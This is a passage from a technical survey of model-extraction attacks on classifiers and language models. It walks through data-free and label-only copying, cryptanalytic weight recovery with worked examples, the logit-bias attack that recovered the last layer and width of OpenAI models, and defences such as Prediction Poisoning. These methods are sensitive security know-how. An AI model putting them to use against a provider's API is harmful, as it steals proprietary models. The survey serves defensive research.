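where *z* is the random input, *G* the generator, *T* the target, *C* the copy and *D* the measure of disagreement. An image on which the copy already matches the target teaches the copy little. As the copy improves, the generator has to produce different images to keep the disagreement high. The images do not need to resemble anything real.

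The attacker can adjust the copy by ordinary training, because its parameters are known. Adjusting the generator is harder because it requires the gradient of the disagreement, which gives the direction and rate at which the disagreement changes as the image changes. Part of that calculation runs through the target, whose parameters are secret, so both groups estimated the gradient from queries. They altered the image slightly in a random direction, queried the target again and compared the two results. For example, if a step of 0.01 raises the disagreement from 0.50 to 0.52, the slope in that direction is about 2. Combining the slopes from several directions gives a rough gradient for the image. The attacker can calculate the rest exactly, because it runs through the attacker's own generator. Estimating the gradient for the image instead of the generator's parameters also saves queries,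 because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, whereas a generator has millions of parameters.

Kariyappa and colleagues measured the disagreement between the copy and the target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *T*ₖ log(*T*ₖ/*C*ₖ), a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the copy approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead used the sum of the absolute differences between the logits, which does not have this problem, and found that it gave more accurate copies. This also works when an API returns only probabilities, because their logarithms equal the logits apart from one constant shared by all the classes.

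On four benchmarks of small images, the copies that Kariyappa and colleagues trained with a generator had 91% to 99% of the target's accuracy. In the same comparison, Knockoff Nets achieved 52% to 97%, depending on how well its public images suited the task. Adding 100 real training examples to the generator method raised its copies' accuracy to between 97% and 100% of the target's and reduced the number of queries by a factor of 2 to 24.

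Copying a classifier without data takes a very large number of queries. Truong and colleagues needed 2 million to reach 99% of the target's accuracy on house numbers and 20 million to reach 92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Image APIs charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries when Orekondy and colleagues checked, so copying the CIFAR-10 classifier would have cost $20,000 to $40,000. The method made more sense against a model running on a device the attacker owned, where queries cost almost nothing.

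### When the API returns only a label

Orekondy and colleagues tested making their 256-class target's answers less informative. When the target returned only the label, the copy reached 76% to 84% of the original accuracy. This rose to 91% with the top two probabilities and 96% with the top five. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals reduced accuracy by only 1%.

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (DNN stands for deep neural network), Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on five targets and found much larger losses for some of them.

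| Target | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Retinal disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues connect the loss to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are many alternatives. That fits the first two rows, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign copy lost less than one point with 43.

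An attacker who receives only labels can partly compensate with more queries, as *Copycat CNN* did by collecting 3.4 million labels. Having only labels is a more serious obstacle to the generator attacks, because a slight change to an image usually leaves its label the same, so the estimated gradient is zero.

### Results compared

The table gives the main results. Each study used its own targets and test images, so the rows are not a ranking. A percentage followed by "of target" is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. This ratio can make a copy look better than it is when there are few classes. On the retinal task, for instance, guessing among five equally common grades would be 20% accurate, about a third of the target's score.

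| Study | Target | Images sent | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | MetaMind, digits | Grown from 150 digits | 9,600 | 94.97% | 81.20% | – |
| Papernot and colleagues | MetaMind, digits | Grown from 100 drawn digits | 6,400 | 94.97% | 67.00% | – |
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Facial expressions | Public photographs | 3.4 million | 88.7% | 83.0% | – |
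| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Nine kinds of object | Public photographs | 3.4 million | 95.3% | 94.0% | – |
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Pedestrian crossings | Public photographs | 3.4 million | 95.8% | 95.0% | – |
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Azure Emotion API | Public photographs | 3.4 million | 35.1% | 34.1% | $342 |
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Azure Emotion API | Faces | 65,660 | 35.1% | 35.4% | $6.57 |
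| Orekondy and colleagues | 256 kinds of object | Random ImageNet | 60,000 | 78.8% | 75.4% | – |
| Orekondy and colleagues | 200 bird species | Random ImageNet | 60,000 | 76.5% | 68.0% | – |
| Orekondy and colleagues | 67 indoor scenes | Random ImageNet | 60,000 | 74.9% | 66.5% | – |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Retinal disease | Random ImageNet | 60,000 | 58.1% | 47.7% | – |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Commercial face API | Public face images | – | – | 76–82% of target | $30 |
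| Kariyappa and colleagues | Four small-image benchmarks | Generated | Millions | – | 91–99% of target | – |
| Truong and colleagues | House numbers | Generated | 2 million | – | 99% of target | – |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Generated | 20 million | 95.5% | 92% of target | – |

### The doubt about pretrained models and suitable data

Atli and colleagues asked whether Knockoff Nets threatened real services or only worked under favourable conditions. They first confirmed the original result, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs to make copies that were 75% to 97% as accurate as the five targets. But in these tests, each target and its copy started from the same kind of network, pretrained on the same ImageNet images that the attacker sent as queries.

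The attack did much worse when the target was a smaller network trained from scratch. On traffic signs the copy reached 54.5% against the target's 91.5%, and on CIFAR-10 it reached 61.4% against 84.5%. These targets differed from the earlier ones in architecture and training method as well as in pretraining, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Architecture alone seems to matter less, since the copy lost only about 5 points when it and the target were both pretrained but had different architectures. Badly chosen queries also greatly reduced accuracy. Using retinal photographs to copy the other four targets gave accuracies between 3.9% and 41.9%.

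Atli and colleagues argued that companies were still at risk, because Knockoff Nets assumes an attacker who doesn't know what the target is for, and a real attacker usually does. Someone copying a bird classifier can collect pictures of birds, which should give a better copy and would look like a normal customer's queries. They didn't measure how accurate such a copy would be, but the $6.57 copy of Microsoft's API supports their argument. So does a test by Orekondy and colleagues, in which copies reached 92% to 105% of the target's accuracy when the attacker had the target's training images without their labels.

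If the attacker already has good images, though, it is less clear how much the target model contributes. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the reported success of extraction comes from the attacker's data, and that research on active learning finds less impressive results in similar settings. Truong and colleagues suspected that, for complex tasks, collecting suitable images could cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

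*Copycat CNN* partly answers this question by training networks on the same relevant images twice, once with the original labels and once with the target's. The target's labels gave slightly better results on expressions (83.4% against 82.5%) and clearly better ones on objects (90.0% against 82.1%) and crossings (94.9% against 92.8%). They could therefore replace human labels without worsening the results on these tasks. That saves a lot when labelling requires an expert and images are easy to find. It saves much less when images are scarce, as with rare diseases, unless the attacker can afford the millions of queries that a generator needs.

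### Later work on image classifiers

Several of these limits became research topics. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) addressed the case where the attacker has neither images nor probabilities, and *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) continued the work on generators. The high query counts of data-free attacks remained a drawback. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts the millions of queries they use with the thousands that Knockoff Nets needs. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) chose queries using deep reinforcement learning, a more elaborate form of trial and error.

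Knockoff Nets became a standard attack for testing defences, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses it as one of its two test attacks. Other researchers returned to calculating a network's weights exactly, or applied imitation to language models, where the attacker can write new queries instead of having to find pictures.

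## Computing a network's actual weights, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who wants a copy that matches the target on every input has to calculate the target's weights, because training on its answers always leaves some differences. In principle, the answers contain enough information to do this. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman, who showed that perfect knowledge of the outputs of one type of network determines its weights, apart from changes that don't affect the outputs. The paper also cites a 1993 result that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-neuron network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But an attacker with API access can choose the inputs, and so can search for the places where the network's behaviour changes abruptly.

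### One neuron and its kink

Most of these attacks target fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, *w·x + b*). When *w·x + b* is negative, the neuron is off and outputs zero. When it is positive, the neuron is on and outputs *w·x + b*, so its graph has a kink where *w·x + b* = 0. The graph of a network of these neurons is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

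Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

*f*(*x*) = 3·max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 4) + max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)

The attacker sees only *f*(*x*) and wants the first neuron's weights, (2, −1), and its constant, −4. Keeping *x*₂ at 0 and varying *x*₁, the attacker measures a slope of 1 near *x*₁ = 1.9 and a slope of 7 near *x*₁ = 2.1, so there must be a kink in between. Binary search would find it, but Jagielski and colleagues used a faster method and extended the two straight lines until they met. The lines here, *x*₁ + 2 and 7*x*₁ − 10, meet at *x*₁ = 2, where both equal 4. One more query confirms that *f*(2, 0) is 4. If there had been several kinks between the two points, the result would almost certainly not have been 4.

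The attacker then measures the slope in each input direction on both sides of the kink.

| Point | Slope along *x*₁ | Slope along *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2.1, 0) | 7 | −2 |
| Difference | 6 | −3 |

The second neuron is on at both points, so its contribution cancels. The difference, (6, −3), is the first neuron's weights multiplied by its output weight, 3. The attacker can't separate the two factors but doesn't need to, because only their product affects the output. If the attacker chooses (2, −1) as the weights, the constant must be −4, since the neuron's input is zero at (2, 0).

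The attacker still doesn't know whether the neuron is on to the right or to the left of the kink. With weights (−2, 1) and a constant of 4 it would be on to the left, and *f* would look exactly the same near the kink if the rest of the network had slopes of (7, −2) instead of (1, 1). The attacker therefore moves away from the kink in a direction that doesn't affect the second neuron. Adding 1 to *x*₁ and subtracting 1 from *x*₂ does this because it leaves their sum unchanged. The API returns 13 at (3, −1), but at (1, 1) it returns 4, the same as at the kink. The neuron is therefore off towards (1, 1) and on towards (3, −1), so its weights are (2, −1). In general, this test needs at least as many inputs as there are neurons in the layer, because otherwise no direction changes one neuron without changing the others.

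Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input. They can then find the last layer by solving a set of linear equations, much like those used to extract logistic regression models in 2016.

All of this depends on precise answers. If the API in the example rounded to one decimal and the attacker measured slopes with steps of 0.01, the computed difference would be (10, 0) instead of (6, −3). Larger steps would reduce the rounding error but might cross other kinks. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that altering the probabilities or returning only labels would defeat their attack.

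### Networks with one hidden layer

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied services that explain their predictions by returning gradients. A single gradient query provides a whole row of slopes in the table above. They proved that an attacker could learn a network with one hidden layer from such queries, and that the number of queries needed did not depend on the number of inputs. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, puts this number on the order of *n* log *n* for *n* hidden neurons.

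Gradients also help an attacker who only wants to train a copy. *SoK* describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. A company that adds explanations to its API may therefore make its model much easier to copy.

Jagielski and colleagues estimated slopes from ordinary queries, as in the worked example, so they did not need gradients. They tested the method on digit classifiers with one hidden layer, assuming an API that returned logits to 64-bit precision. Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. Copying one with 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million queries, and the copy's labels differed on about 2 of the 10,000 images. The average error in the first layer's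 weights was about 0.0000009. Earlier researchers had recovered a similar network from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, with an average error of 0.0025.

About one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong, and each such error made the neuron's constant wrong too. Larger networks had more of these errors. Jagielski and colleagues corrected many of them by keeping the calculated first-layer weights fixed and training the remaining parameters on the target's answers. A copy of a 400,000-parameter network made this way agreed with the target on 99.31% of test images. Adversarial examples made with such copies fooled the target every time.

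### Deeper networks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compared a neural network to a block cipher, which scrambles data in repeated rounds under a secret key. The weights correspond to the key, and querying the network corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages and studies how the cipher encrypts them. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) extends the comparison to the ReLUs, which are the only nonlinear part of such a network, just as substitution tables are the only nonlinear part of a cipher. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be surprising if neural networks withstood these attacks, since nobody designs them to and cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that do.

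Their attack recovers the first layer, "peels it off" by calculating what it passes on, and then treats the second layer as if it were the first. This is harder than it sounds, for several reasons:

- **Mixed kinks.** A search along a line in the input space finds kinks from every layer. The attackers ran the first-layer calculation on all of them. Two kinks caused by the same first-layer neuron gave the same weights, while kinks from deeper neurons gave results that didn't match each other, so the attackers discarded those.
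- **Missing weights.** On average, half of the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given kink, which hides the weights attached to them. The attackers combined partial results from several kinks of the same neuron, using the weights that the results had in common to bring them to the same scale.
- **Growing errors.** An error of one part in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, and that could ruin the third. The attackers used the recovered weights to predict where more kinks should be, measured where they really were, and corrected the weights.

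With these methods they recovered a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. They also recovered several small networks with two or three hidden layers, the largest with 4,020 parameters.

The attackers made strong assumptions. They knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input, and received the raw output to 64-bit precision. Carlini and colleagues expected later work to relax most of these assumptions, but they considered it fundamental that the network uses ReLUs or a similar activation function with kinks.

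### The sign problem

When a layer had more neurons than the attacker could control separately, the attacker could still calculate each neuron's weights up to sign, but the simple test for the sign no longer worked, so Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs one neuron at a time. At a neuron's kink, the attacker changes the input slightly in a direction chosen to affect that neuron as much as possible and the others as little as possible, then does the same in the opposite direction. The ReLU passes the neuron's change on to the output only when the neuron is on, so the direction with the larger effect on the output is probably the one that turns the neuron on. Other neurons can distort the result, so the attacker repeats the test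 at 200 different kinks and takes a vote. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had faster methods, based on solving equations, for the first two hidden layers and the last one.

The method was tested on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.25 million parameters. Finding all the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The network classified 52% of its test images correctly, which is normal for a fully connected network on that task.

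This experiment, on a network with more than a million parameters, recovered only the signs and took the rest of the weights as known, so it did not extract the full network. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the existing method for calculating those weights could not in practice get past the third hidden layer. One cause was that some sets of equations didn't contain enough information to determine a neuron's weights. Another was that kinks from deeper layers sometimes agreed with each other, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed, and were mistaken for neurons in the layer under attack.

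Liu and colleagues corrected both problems and improved the sign test, which had made mistakes on 15 neurons when they repeated it with a limited number of kinks. They then ran the whole attack, using only queries, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. On an image classifier with about 25,000 parameters, the attack took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours, and recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output.

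That percentage overstates how good the copy was, because nearly all of the network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and the missing ones were deeper. At least one missing weight mattered for about a quarter of inputs. On the rest, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the target's. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

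More queries would recover some of the missing weights but not others. The attacker can measure the weight between two neurons only where the later neuron is at its kink. If the earlier neuron is off at all of those points, the weight has no effect there and can't be recovered. It may still affect the output for other inputs that turn both neurons on.

### Recovering weights from labels alone

An attacker can't measure slopes through an API that returns only labels, but the decision boundary of a ReLU network also consists of flat pieces, and it bends wherever it crosses a neuron's kink. The attacker can find points on the boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels. The attacker can then use several nearby points on the same piece to calculate its normal, the direction perpendicular to it.

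At a bend, the two normals differ by a multiple of the neuron's weights. An attacker can use labels to find the direction of each normal but not its length, so a single bend shows only that the weights lie in the plane containing both normals. A second bend caused by the same first-layer neuron gives another plane, and the weights lie along the line where the two planes cross.

The first attack of this kind, in 2024, needed exponential work to find the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) replaced that search with a test. The attacker moves along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance is usually shorter on the neuron's active side, because changes there reach the later layers. The test found every sign in an image classifier,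 but the bends and normals were supplied for the experiment rather than found with queries.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) argue that the test would be very hard to carry out with queries alone. At every bend, the attacker has to decide whether it is real or a measurement error, and measure a new normal vector before continuing. The test also requires 100 to 1,000 starting points per neuron.

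Their alternative uses only measurements that the attacker already has. The normal includes a contribution from the neuron's own weights only on the neuron's active side, so the angle between the normal and those weights varies more from bend to bend on that side. With 50 bends per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right in a network trained on handwritten digits, compared with 337 for the older test. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also recovers signs without trying every combination, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by neuron.

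Ito and colleagues then recovered whole networks from labels alone. They believe they were the first to do this with deep networks trained on real data. The targets classified digits or pictures of clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same labels as their targets on 98.5% to 100% of inputs, which were random noise rather than images.

The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each one with six. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, those queries would cost roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million per network. These networks have about 14,000 parameters, and anyone with the training images could train one in minutes. Exact recovery is now possible when an API returns only labels, but for now it is far too expensive to be worthwhile.

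### Results compared

"Layers" here means hidden layers. The times for the label-only attacks exclude the queries used to locate the bends, which took up nearly all of the total time.

| Study | Target network | Parameters | API returns | Queries | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 layer | 100,000 | Logits | 1.2 million | – | Same label on 99.98% of test images |
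| Carlini and colleagues | 1 layer of 128 | 100,480 | Raw output | 3 million | Under 1 hour | Output within 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2 layers (40, 20) | 4,020 | Raw output | 370,000 | – | Output within 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 3 layers (20, 10, 10) | 1,110 | Raw output | 230,000 | – | Output within 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 layers of 256 | 1.25 million | Raw output | – | About 30 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only |
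| Liu and colleagues | 8 layers of 8, photographs | 25,000 | Raw output | 930 million | 19.5 hours | Within 0.04% on 74% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 layers of 8, digits | 6,800 | Raw output | 300 million | 1.8 hours | Within 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 layers of 16, digits | 13,500 | Label | 5.3 billion | About 2 minutes | Same label on 98.5% of random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 layers of 16, digits | 14,100 | Label | 106 billion | Over 1 hour | Same label on 99.9% of random inputs |

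### Which architectures remain out of reach

Researchers have extended the method to other networks with kinks, such as those built from PReLU neurons, whose output slopes gently for negative inputs instead of staying flat. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports recovering a digit classifier with 39,351 parameters from 3.9 million queries, with no weight off by more than about 0.0000004.

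Convolutional networks are harder to extract when they use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so a neuron can pass through its kink without affecting the output. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) gets around this by using two kinds of input. In the first, a neuron is at its kink and max pooling selects its value. In the second, two neurons tie for the largest value, which produces another kink. The attack needs raw outputs. In August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* described the same task with only labels as an open problem.

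Two papers from September 2026 also drop the assumption that the attacker knows the network's architecture: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. The attack in the second paper targets convolutional networks and is meant to work with any type of output.

Many transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use GELU or SiLU neurons, whose graphs curve smoothly and have no kinks to find. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) instead measures the curvature to work out the directions of the first layer's weights in a feed-forward block, then trains the rest of the copy around them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks another common type of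 block. Both assume that the attacker can feed numbers directly into a single block and read its raw output. A customer of a language model can do neither, because the blocks are deep inside the model.

A transformer also has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover the weights of a layer with a single attention head. Real models use many heads in each layer, and the same paper shows that different weights for such a layer can produce the same outputs, so queries can't always determine which weights the model uses. An attacker might still find weights that work equally well, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies layers with many heads.

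In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list more obstacles. Language models accept tokens, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision, and the models are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way. Recovering all the weights of a commercial language model through its API is therefore still infeasible. The last layer is an exception, because an attacker can calculate it without recovering the earlier ones.

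### The last layer of a language model

Before a language model chooses its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. The last layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce a list of logits, *W·h*. The length of *h*, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest original LLaMA model, for instance, had a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

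The table shows a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. The attacker sees only the three columns of logits.

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt A, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt B, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt C, *h* = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 | (1, 3) | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Each column has five numbers, but column C is twice column A minus column B. Any other prompt would also give a combination of columns A and B, because every hidden state of length two is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). However many prompts the attacker sends, only two columns will be independent. The number of independent columns is called the rank of the table, and it equals the model's width.

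Columns A and B also reveal most of *W*. Together they equal *W·G*, where *G* is the 2×2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden states. The attacker can't find *G* from the logits, because a model with the matrix *W·G* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* would produce the same logits. The attacker therefore knows *W* only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. This leaves 4 of the 10 numbers in *W* undetermined in this example, but only about 13% of them in a model with a width of 4,096 and 32,000 tokens.

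In practice, rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop to almost zero. For five of the six public models they tested, this gave a width within one of the correct value. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2 model, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

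### The attack on OpenAI's models

Commercial APIs did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker could use this bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five and compare each with the token that was already the most likely. Subtracting the added bias gave the differences between the original logits. Repeating this for other tokens recovered all the logits, except for an unknown constant added to every one.

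With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

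OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered *W* only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. After they aligned the recovered matrices with the real ones, the typical error was between 0.0005 and 0.0007. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same vulnerability in 2024.

The layer *W* makes up about 2% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and about 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. It cannot generate text alone, because the rest of the network has to produce the hidden states. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. The width is still useful to a competitor because it gives an idea of a model's total size. The set of logits that a model can produce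 also differs between models, which can help to show where a copy came from.

### How the APIs changed

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested several defenses, each with some drawback for customers or the provider.

Removing the logit bias stops the attack, but some customers use it to control what a model writes. A list of forbidden tokens would serve some of the same purposes without revealing information about the model. A provider could also refuse requests that both use a logit bias and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees no probabilities can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the amount needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one.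 The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned the top five log probabilities.

The provider can also disguise the model's width by adding extra columns to *W* and filling the matching places in the hidden state with random noise, small enough not to affect the model's answers noticeably. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 model look 1,024 wide this way. Adding noise to the logits could also stop the attack, but enough noise to do so might make the model less useful. Researchers had already faced this trade-off when they tried to protect classifiers from imitation.

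## The first defences and their limits, 2017 to 2023

A provider can make imitation harder by changing its answers, looking for suspicious queries or making queries more expensive. Researchers tried all three on image classifiers before language models became the main target. Each method also affects honest customers. Most depend on attackers behaving differently from those customers, which an attacker who already has suitable images often doesn't need to do.

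### Poisoning the copy's training

Rounding, the first output perturbation that researchers tested, makes the probabilities less precise without accounting for how a copy learns from them. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), who had also created Knockoff Nets, looked for the changes that would harm a copy most. They started from the fact that an attacker trains a model on the answers, while an ordinary customer only reads them.

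During training, each answer moves the copy's parameters in a direction given by the gradient. Let *u* be the direction that results from the true answer *y*, and *a* the direction that results from an altered answer *ỹ*. The defence chooses *ỹ* to make the angle between them as large as possible:

max over *ỹ* of 2(1 − cos ∠(*a*, *u*)), subject to Σ |*y*ₖ − *ỹ*ₖ| ≤ ε.

The limit ε protects honest customers. It ranges from 0, which allows no change, to 2, which lets the defence move all of the probability to other classes.

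To find *ỹ*, the defence calculates the angle that would result from giving each class in turn a probability of 1. It picks the class with the largest angle and shifts the true answer towards it until the change reaches ε. The calculation requires the copy's parameters, which the provider doesn't have, so the defence uses a stand-in network, which worked best with fixed random weights.

Suppose a copy has just begun training and gives dog, wolf and cat a probability of one third each. If we consider only the copy's three logits, training pushes each one in proportion to the answer's probability for that class minus the copy's current probability. With ε = 0.8, the defence would shift the answer for a photograph of a dog towards cat.

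| | Dog | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Altered answer | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Push on the copy's logits from the true answer | +0.57 | −0.24 | −0.32 |
| Push from the altered answer | +0.20 | −0.28 | +0.08 |

Dog is still the most probable class, so a customer who wants only the label is unaffected. But training on the altered answer raises the copy's score for cat when it should lower it, and the original and altered answers push the copy's scores in directions about 50° apart. At ε = 1 the altered answer would be (0.45, 0.04, 0.51), and the label would be wrong.

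Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks with 50,000 queries each. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than 1%. On bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the target lost 2%. Random noise that harmed the copy about as much reduced the target's accuracy far more. The defence treats every query separately, without identifying attackers, so spreading queries over several accounts doesn't weaken it.

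These accuracy figures understate the harm to honest customers because they measure only whether the labels are correct. On the digits, Orekondy and colleagues reported that a setting that brought the copy's accuracy below 80% changed the probabilities by a total of 0.95, which means it moved almost half of the probability to the wrong classes. A customer who uses the probabilities to decide which cases a human should check would be badly misled.

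Even large changes to the target's answers mostly just slowed the copy's training. In a test on CIFAR-10 in which the defence knew the copy's parameters, settings that kept the target within 10% of its original accuracy turned the copy's gradient by about 25° on average. Only the maximum change, ε = 2, usually turned it by more than 90°, beyond which training on an answer makes the copy worse. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) introduced a method that disturbs the copy's gradients more.

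### Why it isn't enough to keep the top label

Many customers care mainly about the label, so several defences change the probabilities but leave the top class unchanged. An attacker can defeat all of them by discarding the probabilities and training on the top class, which is the same label an undefended model would return.

On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues tested a version of their own defence that kept the top label and an older defence called reverse sigmoid, which makes the less likely classes harder to tell apart. Both reduced the copy's accuracy when the attacker trained on the probabilities, but most or all of that loss disappeared when the attacker used only the labels.

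Such a defence can still reduce a copy's accuracy as much as returning only labels would. For Knockoff Nets, Orekondy and colleagues measured a loss of 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but 23.4 on the 200 bird species. A provider could get the same protection by returning only the label, without giving customers false probabilities.

The full version of Prediction Poisoning can change the top label, and it lowered the accuracy of even a copy trained only on labels by 9 percentage points. Any defence that alters answers has to return some wrong labels to harm such a copy, and it is difficult to give these to attackers without also giving them to customers.

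### False answers to unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed altering the target's answers depending on the input. They noticed that the attacks of the time all sent images unlike the target's training data, either unrelated photographs or artificially altered ones. The target is usually less confident about such images, so its highest probability, *p*, is a rough measure of how familiar an input is. To sharpen the difference, they trained the target to give every class roughly the same probability when shown images from an unrelated set.

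The provider trains a second model to give wrong answers, by penalising it for assigning probability to the correct class. The API then returns a mixture of the two:

answer = (1 − α) · target's answer + α · false answer, where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(*p* − τ))).

The threshold τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and ν controls how abruptly the answer changes at that threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000. With a threshold of 0.9, an input with *p* = 0.905 would get an answer that was more than 99% genuine, and an input with *p* = 0.895 would get one that was more than 99% false.

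They compared Adaptive Misinformation with Prediction Poisoning on a classifier for 17 kinds of flower. With the target's accuracy at about 91% under both defences, a Knockoff Nets copy reached 63.6% accuracy against Prediction Poisoning and only 14.3% against Adaptive Misinformation. One reason is that poisoned answers still resemble the true ones, whereas the second model's false answers contain no information about the true ones. Adaptive Misinformation also needs less than twice the computation of an undefended model, while Prediction Poisoning calculates gradients for every query.

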